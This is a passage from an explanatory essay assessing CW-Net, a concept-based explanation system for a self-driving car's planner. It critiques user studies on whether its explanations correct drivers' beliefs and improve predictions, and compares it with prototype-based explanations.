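These cases show convincingly that such a display can correct a driver's mistake, but not how often it does. The researchers selected the three situations because the explanations had proved useful, and they don't count the situations in which a false alarm misled the driver. There was also more to explain about this planner than about most. Tomov (2026), an engineer at Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier experimental version that performed competitively but had "notable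 gaps", which CW-Net could help explain. With a planner that makes fewer mistakes, drivers would have fewer wrong ideas to correct, and false alarms would make up a larger share of what they saw.

### From changed beliefs to better predictions

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each situation, and the other received a generic explanation of similar length. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, incorrect belief.

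People who saw CW-Net's explanation rated their agreement with the wrong belief at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw the generic one. The difference is 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a random person from the CW-Net group would agree less than a random person from the other group about 87% of the time.

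But the task was fairly easy. A person who has just read that the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle has an obvious reason to doubt that it stopped because of the passenger zone. A false explanation might have changed their minds just as well. A third group given a plausible but incorrect explanation, such as that the car had detected a pedestrian, would have tested this. The study shows that people understood and accepted CW-Net's explanations, but it didn't test whether they could predict what the car would do next.

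The later studies in *Nature* did measure prediction. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed the answers of the 99 people who remained after attention checks, and compared CW-Net's explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with CW-Net, and in the study of 99 people they also predicted surprising events better. MIT News describes the improvement as significant.

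This is much better evidence than the 2024 study. People can predict most of what an agent does by assuming that nothing will change, and including surprising events guards against this. Speed and steering are also a more demanding comparison than a generic text or no explanation, because they are useful clues to what a car is about to do. For example, a car that is already slowing down will probably keep slowing down.

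The recordings were made on public roads in Las Vegas with a person driving, so the planner's mistakes had no effect on the surrounding traffic. In a self-driving car, a needless stop changes what the drivers behind do, and the next few seconds may look unlike anything in the recordings. The participants also watched on a screen and had no car to control. The Rundown notes that the research has not shown whether CW-Net reduces crashes, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. If this takes too long, a driver may predict the car's behaviour correctly but too late to brake.

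### What is lost without the prototypes

Kenny and colleagues present CW-Net as an extension of PW-Net from specific prototypes to general types, which they consider more robust. A single recorded stop behind a white van on a wet road has many features unrelated to stopping, and a comparison with it may depend on any of them. A type learned from many labelled stops should depend less on these irrelevant features. Types also show engineers which part of the training data is influencing the car, so they know where to look when something goes wrong.

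The trade-off is that CW-Net provides no example that a person could examine to see why it classified a scene as one type or another. A prototype might have helped in the traffic cone case. If the closest recorded scene had shown a parked lorry at the end of a narrow lane, the engineers would still have had to guess which feature mattered, but they could have tested a specific guess, such as whether the narrow lane was responsible.

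Types also take far more preparation than chosen examples. PW-Net needs four chosen examples for Car Racing, while CW-Net's classifier needs a large collection of scenes that people have already labelled by what is happening. Companies that build self-driving cars have such collections, but for most other agents, somebody would first have to decide on the types and label the data.

CW-Net's success supports one idea behind PW-Net: a trained agent can act through quantities with human names without performing noticeably worse, and people can learn something from those quantities. It is not evidence that visual prototypes help people, because participants saw names and percentages instead of example scenes. The reported studies compared CW-Net with generic text and with speed and steering information, but not with prototypes. CW-Net's planner also worked from a symbolic description in which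 objects were already separate. An agent that learns from pixels could match two screens because of the sky or the score, and people would find this even harder to notice from a named type than from a picture.

Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two, since people reason both from examples and from general rules. A simple version would keep the named type and show several recorded scenes that belong to it. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) offers some support from image classification, where people answered 62.1% of questions correctly when each prototype came with several images and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single images. Several examples make it easier to see what a group has in common and which details are accidental. A driver in traffic has no time to study several scenes, so this display would probably suit engineers who examine the drive afterwards, while the driver sees only the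 name.
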